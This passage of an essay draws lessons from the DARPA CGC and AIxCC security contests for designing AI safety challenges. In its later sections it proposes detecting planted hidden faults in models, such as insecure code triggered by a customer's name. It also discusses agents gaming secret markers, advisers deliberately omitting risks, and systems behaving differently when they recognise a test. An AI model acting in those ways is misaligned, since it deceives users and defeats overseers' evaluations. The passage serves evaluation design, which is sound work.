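A closed, purpose-built environment is better when organizers need to know exactly what a score means, because competitors cannot study the programs in advance and language models cannot have memorized their flaws. Trail of Bits raised both problems in its comments on AIxCC. It recommended that DARPA avoid flaws published before the models were trained and draw at least 65 percent of the tasks from projects that competitors did not know beforehand. Otherwise, it warned, a system could score well in the contest but struggle elsewhere. The organizers of the final largely followed this advice, but they still had to police comparisons between the challenge code and the public original. The Cyber Grand Challenge did not need this policing because its DECREE programs were unpublished.

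A closed arena also allows stronger tests, such as the CGC's working attacks and its thousands of functional tests for each program. Chin and colleagues criticize AIxCC for judging only each system's complete output, which leaves no way to credit individual techniques. Repeatable programs in a closed arena make it easier to change one component and see the effect, though the arena doesn't solve this problem automatically.

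The main weakness of artificial programs is that they can reward behavior that would make little sense elsewhere. In the CGC, teams made room for generic defenses by deleting the padding that organizers had added to tiny programs. Price and colleagues concluded that limits on time and memory cannot by themselves make teams write targeted patches for small programs.

An unfamiliar environment is also difficult to practice in. To prevent attacks on the scoring system, DARPA gave CGC teams a partial imitation that could not test attacks, test patches or calculate scores. The teams had to write the missing parts without knowing whether they matched the real system. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that a practice session with the real system began without warning while their database was offline. Rather than miss it, the team ran parts of Mechanical Phish by hand and kept track of them on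 paper.

AIxCC competitors could practice more easily because their tools were already public. lkmidas writes that his team began collecting old flaws before the organizers provided a test server. It gathered more than 200 from over 80 projects. Some were unusable, including flaws in projects that OSS-Fuzz listed as C but that were written in C++. Sorting these out was also useful practice because the contest had many irregular builds.

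### When to choose real code

Real code contains difficulties that organizers might never think to invent. In the first AIxCC practice round, one task included a change written for C23, a recent version of the C language. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had built its program-slicing tool, which finds the code leading to a chosen function, on a compiler too old to process the change. The team had to move to a newer compiler, which represented pointers differently, so it also had to develop a new way to map which functions call which.

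Mongoose, a networking library, caused a different problem for the repair agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its developers merge many source files into one before compiling it, but markers in the merged file make crash reports refer to the original files. The agents repaired the original files instead of the merged one that the compiler used, so an agent could understand the flaw and still produce a useless patch.

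Preparing real projects for a competition can also have lasting value. OSS-Fuzz can keep testing the projects that the AIxCC organizers added to it, and maintainers can keep using competitors' harnesses. Programs invented for a competition have no users who would benefit from repairs.

The disadvantage is that difficult builds can dominate the results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system able to run ordinary fuzzing and simple repair agents reliably would have placed in the top three. That finding is more useful to someone buying a security tool than to a researcher comparing new techniques. The contest's own infrastructure also added work. lkmidas says that whenever the organizers changed their rules, interfaces or build images, his team needed a day or two for repairs unrelated to finding flaws.

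The real codebases in the final were also a selected group, since every scored project had harnesses and a build that OSS-Fuzz supported. Projects without these are common and may be harder to test, but they were not eligible for scoring. Organizers should publish such selection rules beside the results, because the results apply most directly to projects that meet them.

### Guidance for a safety challenge

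A safety challenge is a contest meant to improve assurance that systems behave safely. It could ask competitors to build safer systems, or to find unsafe behavior in systems the organizers provide. Security contests suggest how to decide which parts of a safety challenge should be realistic, although they cannot supply a complete design for one.

Organizers should simplify the platform only where its complexity blocks scoring, and they should be able to name the measurement that would fail without each simplification. DECREE's lack of files meets this test because it helped make runs repeatable. The Linux kernel is a harder case. The emulator setup that Google (2024) built for the semifinal's example task suggests that the kernel could be scored and that the main obstacle was the special preparation it needed.

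A safety challenge that tests an AI agent handling a company's email would need simulated recipients, so that no message reached a real person and every run began in the same state. It could still use an ordinary email program, old conversations with missing context, and a lot of irrelevant mail. Replacing these with ten short messages would make the contest less work to prepare, but it would not make the agent's actions easier to detect.

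Competitions should include both planted problems and unplanted targets. Planted problems provide a detection rate, and unplanted targets test whether the same ability works on problems nobody designed. Organizers should report the two results separately. A combined score has no clear meaning because it adds a share of known problems to an unknown fraction of the natural ones.

In a safety challenge, the organizers could train some models to have a hidden fault, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain customer's name appears. Competitors would look for faults in these models and in unaltered ones without knowing which were which, and the organizers would investigate any unexpected findings in the unaltered models.

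Some targets should also test whether systems can reject false alarms, because a contest that rewards only discoveries would not expose this weakness. In the AIxCC final, five of the 13 warning reports were wrong, and systems that endorsed a report only when they had a matching proof had no way to reject them. Shellphish's and 42-b3yond-6ug's systems relied mainly on a language model's judgment and assessed 9 and 10 reports correctly, only slightly better than the eight they would have got right by calling every report correct.

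**Simple baselines help test scoring rules.** The CGC's designers calculated what an idle team would earn on one service, but that did not show where it would finish overall, which depended on how often rivals' attacks succeeded. Simulating the whole final with different success rates would probably have shown that an idle team could finish near the top.

Organizers could go further by building baselines themselves, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Google's trial of the kernel task is a partial precedent, since it exposed practical problems before the semifinal. For a safety challenge in which competitors detect hidden faults, useful baselines would include a program that flags every model, one that flags none, and an ordinary language model given a short prompt. If an elaborate system cannot beat these baselines, its score provides little evidence about its method.

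**Competitions should have people review a sample of accepted answers.** *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, also mentions the manual review after the AIxCC final. That review was practical because only about 200 patches counted toward accuracy. In a laboratory study by Zhang and colleagues, language-model use cost only $120 for one agent and $222 for the other, but reviewing their 53 and 57 passing patches took about one person-week per agent. At that pace, reviewing the final's patches would take about four person-weeks, but reviewing 10,000 accepted answers would take more than three person-years.

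A random sample can estimate the error rate with much less work. If 40 percent of a team's accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 50 estimates that rate to within about 14 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and a sample of 200 to within about 7. The larger sample would be enough to show that an automatic check accepts many bad answers, but not to distinguish two teams whose error rates differ by 3 points. Organizers should sample every team's answers and review more of them where an error could change who wins a prize.

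Competitors should know the review criteria in advance, to avoid the confusion that the CGC's hidden performance penalties caused. The organizers can disclose the criteria and still keep the test cases secret.

**Organizers should widen a competition in stages.** Zhang and colleagues write that the AIxCC organizers considered it unrealistic to perfect their design in advance, because more than 100 organizations were involved and AI was changing quickly, so they used the semifinal and practice rounds to find mistakes. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* gives two reasons for the semifinal's tight limits. Methods that require unlimited computing might not scale to the amount of software people produce, and letting teams use their own resources could be unfair.

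The final then allowed custom models, team-managed infrastructure and much larger budgets. Trail of Bits welcomed this because it could build something closer to a practical security tool. But the organizers increased resources while dropping the kernel, so the semifinal and final don't form a sequence from easy to hard. It would be better to expand one part of the competition at a time and keep some tasks from the previous stage. Organizers could then tell whether a lower score came from the new conditions or from a weaker system.

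For future security contests, Zhang and colleagues suggest having systems write their own harnesses, handle arbitrary builds, and collaborate or attack each other's patches. All of these would make the work more realistic, but having systems write harnesses would remove one of the fixed conditions that made the AIxCC final scorable. Organizers would need a reliable way to reject crashes caused by bad harnesses before awarding prizes for such tasks. Until then, they could run the tasks unscored, as AIxCC did with five projects, but also publish what reviewers learned.

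### Properties with no crash to detect

A crash is an unusually convenient sign of a security flaw. A program can detect it, anyone with the same build can usually reproduce it, and one example is enough to show that something went wrong. Contest organizers need this kind of evidence for scoring, and practitioners want it too. Theori, which audits code for customers, says that requiring an input that triggers each flaw keeps its analysts from wasting time on false alarms.

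Even in security, a crash is an imperfect sign of a serious flaw, since some crashes do not matter and some serious flaws cause none. Engineers have partly addressed this by creating other signs, such as sanitizer reports and the CGC's secret page.

Organizers of safety competitions can sometimes do the same. They could put a marked secret in an AI agent's files and check whether it appears in an outgoing message, or record any attempt to open a folder the agent has no permission to use. These tests score only the specific actions that organizers have ruled out, so they miss an agent that reveals the secret in different words or causes harm without opening the folder. If competitors know about the marker, they may build a system that protects little besides the marker.

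Many safety properties are harder to turn into a signal. If an AI adviser leaves an important risk out of its answer, the text looks ordinary and no program stops. To decide whether the adviser misled the user, a judge has to know whether the risk mattered, whether the adviser had information about it, and whether a reasonable answer could have omitted it. Deciding whether the omission was deliberate is harder still, because a mistake could produce the same words.

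Moving the adviser from an invented office to a real one would not answer these questions. The conversations would be more realistic, so a correct judgment would be more informative about ordinary use. But judging would still not be automatic, and the judge would have more background facts to check and a wider range of reasonable responses to consider.

Safety claims are also often about what a system will never do, which a crash cannot prove because it shows only that something can happen. Even if a system behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a service used a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use and that the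 system does not behave differently when it recognizes a test. Realistic trials make these assumptions more plausible but cannot prove them.

For properties that need judgment, organizers should check before the contest that qualified people can judge them consistently, for example by having several reviewers assess the same answers independently. Team Atlanta's reviewers agreed on all but four of 630 patches, but they knew the flaw each patch was meant to fix and could inspect the program's normal behavior. Reviewers asked whether an adviser was misleading would probably disagree more often. If their disagreements are larger than the differences between competitors, organizers can still publish the cases for study but should not use the scores to name a winner.
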